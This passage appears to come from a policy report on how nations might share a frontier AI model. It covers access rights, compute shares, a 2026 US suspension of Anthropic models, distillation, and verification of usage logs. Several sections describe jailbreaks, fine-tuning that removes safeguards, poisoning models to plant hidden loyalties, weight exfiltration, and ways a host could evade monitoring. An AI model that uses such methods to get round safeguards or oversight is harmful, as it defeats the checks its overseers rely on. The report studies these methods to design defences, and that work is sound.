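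- Every member has a guaranteed share of computing time, even when demand is at its highest.

The promise about dates has to cover the host's own agencies, because governments want to see new models early. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a US order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. If a joint project released a new version every three months, roughly the gap between Moonshot's last two, a host with a 30-day preview would be the only user of the best version about a third of the time. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, asks whether a security review needs 30 days or whether that was just the period negotiators could agree on.

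A right to "the model" may not include its updates either. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency did not have access to the newer version, 5.1.

Members could compare hashes to check that they have the same weights, but models with identical weights can still behave differently. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models in the June order, are the same model underneath. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has more safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. The company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well. A host could keep a Mythos version for itself and give its partners a Fable version, and the hashes would still match.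 The treaty would therefore also have to cover the classifiers and standing instructions.

Permitted uses already differ by user. Grimm writes in *Getting frontier access* that the US National Security Agency uses Mythos to conduct cyberattacks, while Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its outside partners for defensive work.

Fine-tuning is harder to share fairly because it can remove the model's safeguards. In 2023 Qi and colleagues got GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The project would probably want to test each fine-tuned version before a member used it, and the host's engineers might then delay other countries' versions and approve their own with little scrutiny. A member that fine-tunes the model on the host's machines also has to send its data there, which may be unacceptable for tax records or military plans.

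### Ten times the chips

Suppose that the United States and Canada each hold a copy of the model with identical rights, and that a machine with eight chips can run 50 AI agents at once. The United States has ten times as many chips. Both countries want to check a million programs for security flaws, which takes an agent an hour per program:

| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 800 | 8,000 |
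| Agents at once | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Time to check everything | 200 hours | 20 hours |

The United States finishes more than a week before Canada. It could spend that week exploiting flaws in Canadian systems that Canada's agents had not reached yet. Equal permission to use the model still leaves the two countries with very unequal power.

A central service could narrow the gap by giving each member a fixed share of the computing time. These shares would be hardest to honour during a fast-spreading cyberattack, when every member wants the model at once and the host will be tempted to serve its own agencies first. With five members, the treaty might guarantee each of them 15 per cent of capacity at all times and let them bid for the other 25 per cent. Members could lend out time they weren't using, as long as they could get it back within minutes.

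Equal shares aren't obviously right, though. If the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal each got a ninth of the computing, New Zealand would have more than 60 times as much per person as the United States. The largest contributor would be very unlikely to agree to that. Shares based on contributions are more realistic, but the treaty would then promise proportional rather than equal access, and the richest member could buy a bigger share.

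### One service or many copies

The members could all send their requests to a central service, or each could run a local copy, the two options that Belfield describes.

A central service is easier to guard, but the host can cut off access or quietly degrade it. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. If a host used similar software without the notice, a partner might get answers from a weaker model for months. The partner could regularly send test questions and compare its scores with other members' scores, but the host might recognise the tests and answer them with the better model.

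The host may also be able to read what its partners ask. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. This is a sensible precaution against criminals, but in a joint project it could leave a month of a foreign ministry's questions on the host's servers. Confidential computing would help protect them, unless the host can break into the chips.

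If each member runs its own copy of the model locally, the host can't cut off access, and each member's queries stay in its own country. Open-weight models already work this way. A country that has downloaded one can keep using it after a dispute. TahawulTech's *Meta expands AI access to US allies* reports that Meta provided its Llama models to several allied countries in Europe and Asia for national security work.

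But each copy is another chance for theft. If nine countries each had a 2 per cent chance per year of losing their copy, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.98⁹ = 16.6 per cent

Sealed chips would make theft harder, but if their rules expired, they would bring back the possibility of a cut-off.

Even with a local copy, a country might also depend on Washington for chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule of November 2026 that added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of worries that the chips would end up in China. The rule exempts many transactions with companies headquartered in the United States.

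The project could combine the two options by running the newest version centrally and letting members hold the previous one. A member that was cut off would then lose a few months of progress, and anyone who stole a member's copy would get the older model. This compromise seems reasonable for hospitals and tax offices, but less so for cyber defence, where a slightly better model may find flaws that the older one misses.

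### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and released Mythos 5 the same day only to a small group of partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US Government export control directive requiring it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to RUSI, the letter came from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users'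 nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The government cited national security. Bove (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Bove also cites a Politico report that the government had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that the company's chief executive had resisted.

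Anthropic obeyed but argued that the order was disproportionate. It said the letter gave no details of the concern, and that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed nothing unique to Mythos. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. It said governments would essentially halt all new frontier models if they applied this standard to the whole industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its models back.

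The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies by Bove's count. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It also promised the government more early access to future models. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved users, and foreign partners had to wait while Anthropic discussed with the government how to expand access. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

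### Who counts as a trusted partner?

The order came just before the G7 summit in France, where allied governments sought an exemption. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites diplomats who said that delegates had talked to Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. According to the Jerusalem Post, the G7 countries wanted the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. A White House official replied that there was an open line of communication with allies. RUSI found the summit's outcome inconclusive.

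Access was still in dispute when NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington now decided which allies could use the most capable models for cyber operations, and that only a few countries, including the UK, could evaluate Mythos at first. She expected the official programme to barely mention the matter.

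The United States has since made its control over access more regular, but not much more open. In late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company saying this should not become "the long-term default". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) cites a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of partners. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that the government did not plan to publish its framework for reviewing new models.

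ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5 three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). A long wait was not inevitable, since ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The EU also had some leverage. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson who said that the EU would ensure access to Mythos if needed once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. However, those powers only let the office evaluate a model and don't entitle European hospitals or armies to use it.

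None of this has given allies a guarantee of access. On 9 November nine governments, including those of France, Japan, Canada and the UK, signed a declaration in Paris together with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The declaration, reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits them to common evaluation methods and incident reporting. It gives no country a right to use a model, and the United States did not sign it.

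RUSI objects that "trusted partner" is a political label rather than a technical level of access. It wants published criteria, time limits and recourse for those who are refused. A joint project would need the same safeguards, because a treaty that promised equal access to "trusted members" would let whoever decided which members were trusted exclude the others.

### What the host did not need

The United States cut off the whole world with a letter to a company under its jurisdiction. It didn't need to touch the weights, send anyone into a data centre or break an agreement. None of the locks in the earlier sections would have prevented this, because they stop a state from taking a model but can't force it to keep one running. Only a copy abroad, with chips to run it, would have kept the model available to other countries.

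The ban on foreign employees might matter even more in a joint project. A host that issued the same order there would remove its partners' engineers and inspectors from the building just when they most needed to know whether anyone was copying the file.

The order also hurt Americans, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and this may have helped to end it quickly. A joint project would probably lack this accidental protection, because each member state would have separate accounts and the host could block one country without inconveniencing its own citizens. The treaty could try to restore the protection by requiring any suspension to apply to every member, including the host's own agencies. The partners would still have to verify that the host wasn't secretly running another copy.

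A host might treat co-owners differently. In June 2026 the allies were customers of a private company, with no joint project, votes, key shares or treaty. The government cited a security flaw, not a quarrel with an ally, and reversed the order after 18 days. A host would lose more by breaking a treaty with countries that had paid for the model, though it might also gain more.

Many countries have responded by trying to depend less on American models. RUSI mentions a British industrial coalition planning a "fully sovereign" frontier model and a national programme in Singapore built on Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model. Such alternatives limit the damage a cut-off can do. The Next Web reported that Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable 5 on at least one independent benchmark. A partner with a good substitute can more easily manage without the shared model, but it also has less reason to join the project.

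### Learning from the answers

Even if nobody can copy the weights, members can copy much of what the model does through distillation. A state would send the shared model a large number of questions, collect the answers, and train its own model to produce similar ones. It would need chips and a reasonably good model to start from.

This can work very well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, produced mainly with its own large models. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics exam. R1, the large model it had learned from, has about twenty times as many weights and solved 79.8 per cent. The same small model solved only 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

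Companies treat distillation by competitors as theft. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's defences include classifiers that flag suspicious patterns, such as many accounts sending similar requests, and stricter checks on who opens an account.

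These defences would work poorly against a member state, which has a right to its account and a good excuse for heavy use. If 100,000 civil servants each sent 20 requests a day, they would produce 16 million exchanges in eight working days. A government could mix its distillation questions with that traffic, or save the answers its civil servants received anyway.

The project could make the answers less useful for training other models. Some developers hide the model's full reasoning and show only a summary, because the reasoning is especially useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) slightly changes how the model chooses its words, so that another model trained on the text learns less. This makes the answers somewhat worse. Hiding the reasoning also creates a new inequality if the host can still read it, and it removes one way for the partners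 to check the model's behaviour.

It might be better to allow some distillation openly. A small member would then have a weaker model of its own to fall back on after a cut-off, and the treaty could at least set rules for that model's safeguards. Rivals would find this much harder to accept, because each would be helping to train the other's next model.

### A model that secretly favours one member

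Members could have equal access and still get unequal advice. An engineer might secretly train the model to favour the United States by mixing ordinary examples with some that give Japanese trade officials slightly worse advice and others in which the model denies favouring anybody. The model would then behave normally unless it detected that the user was a Japanese official.

Training a loyalty into a model may not take many examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues hid documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input, even though the largest model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Gibberish is much simpler to train into a model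 than biased advice, so a loyalty might well need more documents.

Something similar can happen without anybody intending it. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with security flaws in 19 per cent of its tests. The figure rose to 27.2 per cent when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, rather than deliberate sabotage. A partner whose software came out slightly worse would also have trouble telling whether the cause was accidental or deliberate.

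Tests for hidden goals have had mixed results. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic secretly trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth team, like a member with central access, could only send the model questions, and it failed.

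*AuditBench* (2026) tested detection on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that asked the model many varied questions, and tools for examining the model's insides helped less. Members that can only ask questions may therefore still be able to find hidden behaviour. But some of the training methods used to hide the behaviour made it much harder to find, and a state that wanted to plant a loyalty would presumably choose one of those methods.

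The most direct test is to send the same request many times, changing only the user's nationality. A member would need about 400 requests for each nationality to have a four-in-five chance of noticing a difference as large as the one in CrowdStrike's tests. That is easy if the member knows what to vary. But the loyalty might appear only when a request mentions a particular ministry, treaty or weapon, and nobody can try every combination.

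The members should therefore watch how the model is made. Engineers from several governments could review the training data and record a hash of it, and the treaty could forbid further training unless they were present. Inspectors would also want to examine the weights, but joint custody is meant to prevent any one member from doing so freely. They could work at a guarded site, on machines that let them run agreed tests but not take the weights away.

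## Can usage logs show that no member is using the model in secret?

Usage logs can show this only for machines that the partners already monitor. If a log records who ran the model, when and how much, cryptography can reveal whether anyone has changed an entry. Inspectors can also rerun some of the requests to check whether the entries are true. Neither method would reveal a second copy of the model in a building that the partners don't know about.

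### One hash for the whole log

A hash, the short fingerprint that members could use to compare two weights files, can also protect a log. The host builds a hash tree by hashing every entry, joining the hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating until one hash is left. Every member keeps a copy of this top hash.

Suppose one day's log has four entries, each giving the hours of computing one country used. A toy hash function could square a number and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. Canada used 12 hours, and 12 squared is 144, so its hash is 47. To join two hashes, the function doubles the left one, adds the right one, and hashes the sum in the same way.

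| | Hash of the original log | Hash after one change |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 12 hours | 47 | 47 |
| Japan, 7 hours | 49 | 49 |
| United States, 30 hours, later changed to 3 | 27 | 9 |
| Germany, 9 hours | 81 | 81 |
| Canada and Japan | 79 | 79 |
| United States and Germany | 86 | 4 |
| Top hash | 75 | 54 |

Suppose the United States, which hosts the log, changes its entry from 30 hours to 3 hours. This changes every hash above the entry, including the top one. The other countries still hold the old top hash, 75, so they can see that somebody has altered the log. If they also kept the lower hashes, they can trace the change to the American entry.

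Japan can check that the log includes its own entry without seeing anyone else's. To recalculate the top hash, it needs only Canada's hash (47) and the joint hash for the United States and Germany (86) in addition to its own entry. In a log with a million entries, it would need about 20 hashes.

The toy function is easy to cheat, because 67 hours give the same hash as 30. Real hash functions typically have about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash. The members would also have to compare their top hashes, because otherwise the host could show Canada one log and Japan another.

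A matching top hash proves that nobody has changed the entries since the members received it, but not that the entries were true or complete when the host wrote them. If the United States falsely records 3 hours from the start, or leaves out its night-time use, the hashes will still match.

### Running a request again

Inspectors can check whether log entries are true by repeating some of the logged requests and comparing the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this. The log stores each question and answer, the versions of the model and the software, and the random seed, a number that fixes the random part of how the model chooses its words. A separate server then re-runs a random sample of the requests. The system is designed to catch an intruder who smuggles out the weights by hiding them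 in ordinary answers, but it could also expose a host that gave its partners a weaker model than the one in the log.

If the host could predict which answers the inspectors will check, it could cheat on the rest. The inspectors should therefore draw the sample themselves, and only after the host has sent out the day's top hash and can no longer change the entries.

Comparing the answers is harder than it sounds. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which a large model answered the same question 1,000 times, with the randomness switched off, and produced 80 different answers. The cause is rounding. Suppose that a chip keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

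- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding;
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

The order of the additions depends partly on how many other requests the chip is handling, and a different order can slightly change the result. That difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the two answers diverge from there.

Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by feeding the recorded question and answer into the model together. At each position, they check which token the model would have chosen next with the recorded seed. One mismatch then doesn't affect later positions, and the check typically processes text three to five times as fast as the model writes it. Over 98 per cent of tokens match when the provider is honest, so the inspectors look for more or larger mismatches than rounding would cause.

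About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a full model almost perfectly from a version compressed to four bits per weight. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one of the three models, the basic method couldn't reliably detect the smallest changes when the unmodified model's answers came from several types of chip.

### Making the answers match exactly

The rounding isn't truly random, though. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary software on Nvidia chips gave results identical to the last bit when the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, the way the model was spread over the chips, and the number of requests processed together all stayed the same. Some compressed models were exceptions. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and exactly reproduces the calculations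 of four types of Nvidia chip, but he tested it on a small model with four billion weights.

Exact matching could also expose a host that runs secret requests alongside the recorded ones. If the log shows eight requests processed together but the chip really processed nine, the rounding in the recorded answers may change. This doesn't always work, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and the number of requests made no difference when the chips were reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

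A project could instead use software that rounds the same way however many requests there are. *Vosti* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, vLLM and the similar program SGLang have all brought such modes into production. These modes reduce output, though estimates of the loss vary. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) says that the first version reduced output by about 61.5 per cent and that SGLang cut the loss to about 34 per cent. Cankaya puts the loss for the original method at about 20 per cent, and notes that DeepSeek claims very little loss for its own. This software makes re-running simpler, but it would also help a dishonest host by removing the trace that an extra request might leave.

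The checking itself takes little computing power. Cankaya considers a sample of 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Three server processors could do the basic arithmetic in a day, but it would take at least 30 to also reproduce the chips' rounding in that time.

### Checking 3,000 answers

A host that wants to hide its own use will probably leave it out of the log rather than write a false entry that inspectors could test. To catch this, the inspectors need a separate record of what left the data centre.

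*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that hashes everything entering or leaving the building. The host keeps the data, and the partners receive only the hashes. Both sides get a copy of the signal through a passive optical splitter, so the host can confirm that only hashes reach its partners, and neither side has to trust the other's chips. The partners can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it. Nobody has yet tested the full device, but its designers expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

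Suppose that 0.1 per cent of the answers that the gateway captures have no entry in the log. The inspectors pick 3,000 captured answers at random and ask for the log entry for each. The chance that they find at least one without an entry is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 95 per cent

The total number of answers hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than 3,000. What matters is the share that the host hides:

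| Share of answers without an entry | Chance that 3,000 checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 26% |
| 0.001% | 3% |

On a service that sends ten million answers a day, 1,000 secret answers would make up 0.01 per cent of the daily total. One day of checks would probably miss them, but ten days of checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching the host.

The calculation covers only answers that pass through the gateway, but an official inside the building could read an answer on a screen and walk out with it. Secret work can also have a very short result. A model might search a partner's software for a week and produce a one-page list of flaws.

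### Accounting for chips and power

Inspectors could also check whether the log accounts for all the chips' time. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this "compute accounting" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours available each day. If logged work accounts for 210,000 of them and repairs account for another 20,000, the remaining 10,000 are unexplained. That is only 4 per cent of the total, but enough to run 52 copies of Kimi K3 all day at eight chips per copy.

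The host will presumably say that those chips were idle. A power meter is an imperfect check on that claim, because the energy a chip needs for one operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation on Nvidia's A100 chip in the same number format, depending mostly on the numbers involved. A host could do its declared work with numbers that need less energy, claim that it had used numbers that need more, and use the difference for other work.

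In one test, researchers hid work equal to 41 per cent of a chip's capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run. In theory the hidden work could reach 116 per cent of capacity, because it may use a faster number format than the declared work. Further restrictions lower this limit to 5.9 per cent, but one of them requires the partners to observe the chip's clock speed, and no method for doing so is ready to use.

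Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free, and full declared use leaves none. Inspectors could therefore ask the host to fill spare hours with harmless calculations they can check, though this would waste electricity.

Sensors seem better at detecting secret training, which a member might use to alter the model. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and first recorded permitted work. He then hid 188 episodes of training among declared inference, and the monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds. But he used a very small model, and the method can fail without warning if the host trains a model while the inspectors make their first recording. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated power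 data for whole data centres and detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

These training detectors wouldn't expose unlogged questions, because answering them draws current in the same way as answering logged ones.

### A copy somewhere else

If a member has a secret copy outside the monitored sites, inspectors will never sample its answers, so a million checks would be no more likely to find the copy than 3,000. To know that a log is complete, the members have to know every place where the weights run.

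*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into two problems, accounting for all work in known data centres and making sure that nobody has hidden ones. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, since few companies make advanced chips and many small sites can work together as one.

Chip tracking works best against large operations. Baker and colleagues consider operations that use thousands of chips over several months, but a single copy of a frontier model may need only eight or sixteen chips, and one copy might be enough for a small intelligence unit. A state could perhaps leave that many chips off the register or report them as broken.

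It is probably easier to stop the weights from leaving in the first place. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping them in one well-guarded data centre and watching it closely. Re-running the model's answers to check them also helps, because it leaves a thief much less room to hide weights in the answers. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, at a terabyte of answers a day, this would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. A busier service gives a thief more room, and Cankaya and colleagues use the same results to calculate that a site with 200,000 chips at full capacity could leak a terabyte in under three days, even with these checks.

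If a copy of the model has already left joint custody, the members mostly have to rely on people to reveal it. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence agencies. Running a secret copy takes technicians, and one of them might talk, but it is hard to say how likely that is when the host government has picked them for loyalty. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models and finds none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

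### What a log would give away

A complete log would be valuable intelligence because it could show which weapons a country was designing, whose networks it was probing and what its diplomats planned to offer. Even if the log left out the text of the requests, a burst of them from a defence ministry at three in the morning might reveal that an operation was about to start. The members would therefore need a way to check the log without reading it.

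The simplest log records only totals, such as the number of tokens each country used in a month. This hides the questions, the answers and the time of each request. If the totals were accurate, partners could see roughly whether each country was keeping to its share of computing time. But inspectors can't check a total by re-running requests, so they would have to compare it with the chip-hours and the power bill, which leaves a lot of room for cheating. Totals also don't show what anyone used the model for.

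Inspectors could check the log more closely if each country encrypted its own entries before adding them and inspectors could ask it to open a random sample. Each entry should include a long random number, because otherwise a partner could guess a short question, hash it and see whether the hash matched. A country that sent a fifth of all requests would have to open about 600 entries in a sample of 3,000, and some of those might contain military secrets. The treaty would have to treat a refusal as a breach, or countries would refuse whenever an entry was embarrassing.

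The members could keep those entries secret by re-running them in a sealed facility that reports only whether the answers match. Both sides would have to trust the facility, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A match would show only that the answer was genuine, so the facility would also have to test the request's contents to find out whether the request was permitted.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for such a facility. The host would produce a mathematical proof that a given answer came from a given model, and anyone could check it without learning the weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) examines systems in which the person checking the proof sees the question and the answer. Members would need a version that hid both.

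A proof of this kind doesn't show how much computing the host did. Gong and colleagues describe a provider that claims to run a large model but fills most of it with weights that do nothing, so it can answer with as little computing as a small one needs and still produce valid proofs. A joint project could prevent this by agreeing on the hash of the real weights in advance. But no proof would cover a request the host never declared.

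The proofs are also slow to make. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took over 13 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. If every token needed its own proof, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days. A single proof for the whole answer should be much faster, and the host could make it afterwards, for a sample of requests only. However, Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many weights as the model in that example.

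## How have earlier arrangements for shared control of strategic technology worked?

States have shared control of nuclear weapons and nuclear fuel for decades without any publicly known case of one partner seizing them from another. They have done less well at ensuring that partners get what they paid for. These cases test shared control harder than Intelsat or the internet's root key, because a government has much more to gain from taking a warhead.

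### Two keys for sixty missiles

In February 1958 Britain agreed to host Thor, an American missile that could carry a nuclear warhead 1,500 miles. British crews operated the 60 missiles and American officers kept custody of the warheads, as Twigge and Scott (2000) explain in *The Other Other Missiles of October*. A launch needed the consent of both governments. Each government sent orders through its own chain of command and had an officer with a key at the site. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a nuclear strike by not turning its key.

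The original plan was to store the warheads separately from the Thor missiles. A missile would have needed 57 hours to get ready if its warhead was at Lakenheath, an air base in eastern England, or 24 hours if it was at one of the main missile bases. With the warhead already fitted, it needed 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 the decision was made to fit the warheads permanently. The Pentagon had earlier assured Congress that it would keep warheads and missiles apart. A memo to Christian Herter, the US Secretary of State, raised doubts about whether the Americans still had exclusive custody when "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys".

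The British and American governments gave up most of the physical separation between Thor missiles and their warheads to save time. Members of an AI project would face a similar choice whenever they decrypted stored weights to run the model.

The keys also had faults. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to correct the problem on every Thor missile. Another officer recalled that working out how to get around the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently with the aim of improving the system. Twigge and Scott think British crews could perhaps have armed their missiles without American consent. They consider it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have done so without British consent, because only one American took part in each launch. Although the two vetoes were equal on paper, Britain's was stronger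 because Britain supplied nearly everyone at the site.

The keys to the Thor missiles didn't control preparations for a launch. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command, had 59 of the 60 missiles made ready to launch within 15 minutes. He apparently didn't consult the Americans, though their headquarters in Britain would have known. By then Britain had decided to retire Thor, which was expensive and too vulnerable to survive a Soviet first strike. The last missiles left service in August 1963, and neither government had tried to use them without the other.

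### American bombs on allied bases

The United States also stored nuclear weapons in other NATO countries from the 1950s. Under the usual arrangement, the ally owned the aircraft or missile and the Americans guarded the warhead. Neither could use the weapon without the other, unless the ally took the warhead by force.

Turkey was where American officials worried most about losing control of their nuclear weapons, according to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington. After the military coup of 1960, the staff of a congressional committee warned that coup leaders "might seize control of one or more of the inadequately protected weapons". The staff had heard that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, had twice almost ordered the weapons out of the country. Norstad denied it and said officers had only done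 a routine review of the evacuation plans.

President Kennedy stopped sending more nuclear weapons to allies until there were plans to lock them, according to another National Security Archive collection. In June 1962 he ordered coded locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those meant for American forces, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, explained in an accompanying document that many of the weapons would get an electromechanical lock that kept them from working until someone entered a preset number. On some bombs, a combination lock would instead cover the socket for the arming plug. Wiesner expected the work to cost $23.4 million and finish in August 1964.

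The locks meant that holding a weapon was no longer enough to use it, just as holding stored weights is not enough to use them when the key is divided. Wiesner thought the locks would stop a lone psychotic and deter soldiers from using a weapon without permission in a crisis, but would only partly solve the problem of seizure. To make a captured weapon useless to a foreign power, engineers would have to find a way for it to destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock. Petrie and Aarne describe sealed AI chips meant to do much the same by erasing their keys when someone breaks in.

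Wiesner noted that any level of command, down to the American custodian at the base, could keep the numbers that opened the locks. Leaving them with the custodian would keep the weapons as ready for use as before, but a host country that seized the base could threaten him until he gave them up. If a distant headquarters kept them, the host would have to defeat the lock itself.

The United States used locks to protect its nuclear weapons abroad, but it also considered removing them from a host country. In 1975 Turkey began closing American bases after Congress cut off its military aid. At a White House meeting that August, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger suggested telling the Turkish government that there had been some "mistake" and taking the weapons out. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General George Brown, said that "a couple of Turks" had wandered into areas that were presumably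 the storage sites. Turkey never seized a weapon, as far as is publicly known, and about 50 American bombs were still there in 2019. An owner that fears seizure can try to remove a bomb in time, but removing an AI model from a host's data centre would help only if the host had not already copied it.

### Spreading the plants

In March 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it expected others to catch up within five to twenty years. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed to put the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry under an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority. The agency would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, and build and operate the plants that could make material for bombs. Countries could still do research and run safer reactors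 under licence.

The report rejected a simpler plan in which countries kept their own plants and promised not to make bombs. An inspector at a national plant would have to work out whether a lawful operation had a secret military purpose. If only the agency could mine uranium, any other mine would be a warning, whatever its stated purpose. The report also argued that a secret programme would have to include every step from mining to making the bomb, and that nobody could hide so many large and unusual operations.

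The agency's plants had to be located in some country, and the report argued that the agency could not defend them if that country tried to seize them. A United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". The report therefore proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among several countries so that a seizure would not give any country a decisive lead.

The agency might have one plant in each of four countries, each able to make material for one bomb a month. If one country seized its plant, the other three could take over theirs and together make three bombs for every one the first country made. If all four plants were in the first country, the others would have none. A seizure would also be obvious, and the report predicted that the other countries would have time to respond before the plant had produced many weapons. To give them more time, it proposed that the agency keep stockpiles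 small and, where possible, in a form unsuitable for bombs.

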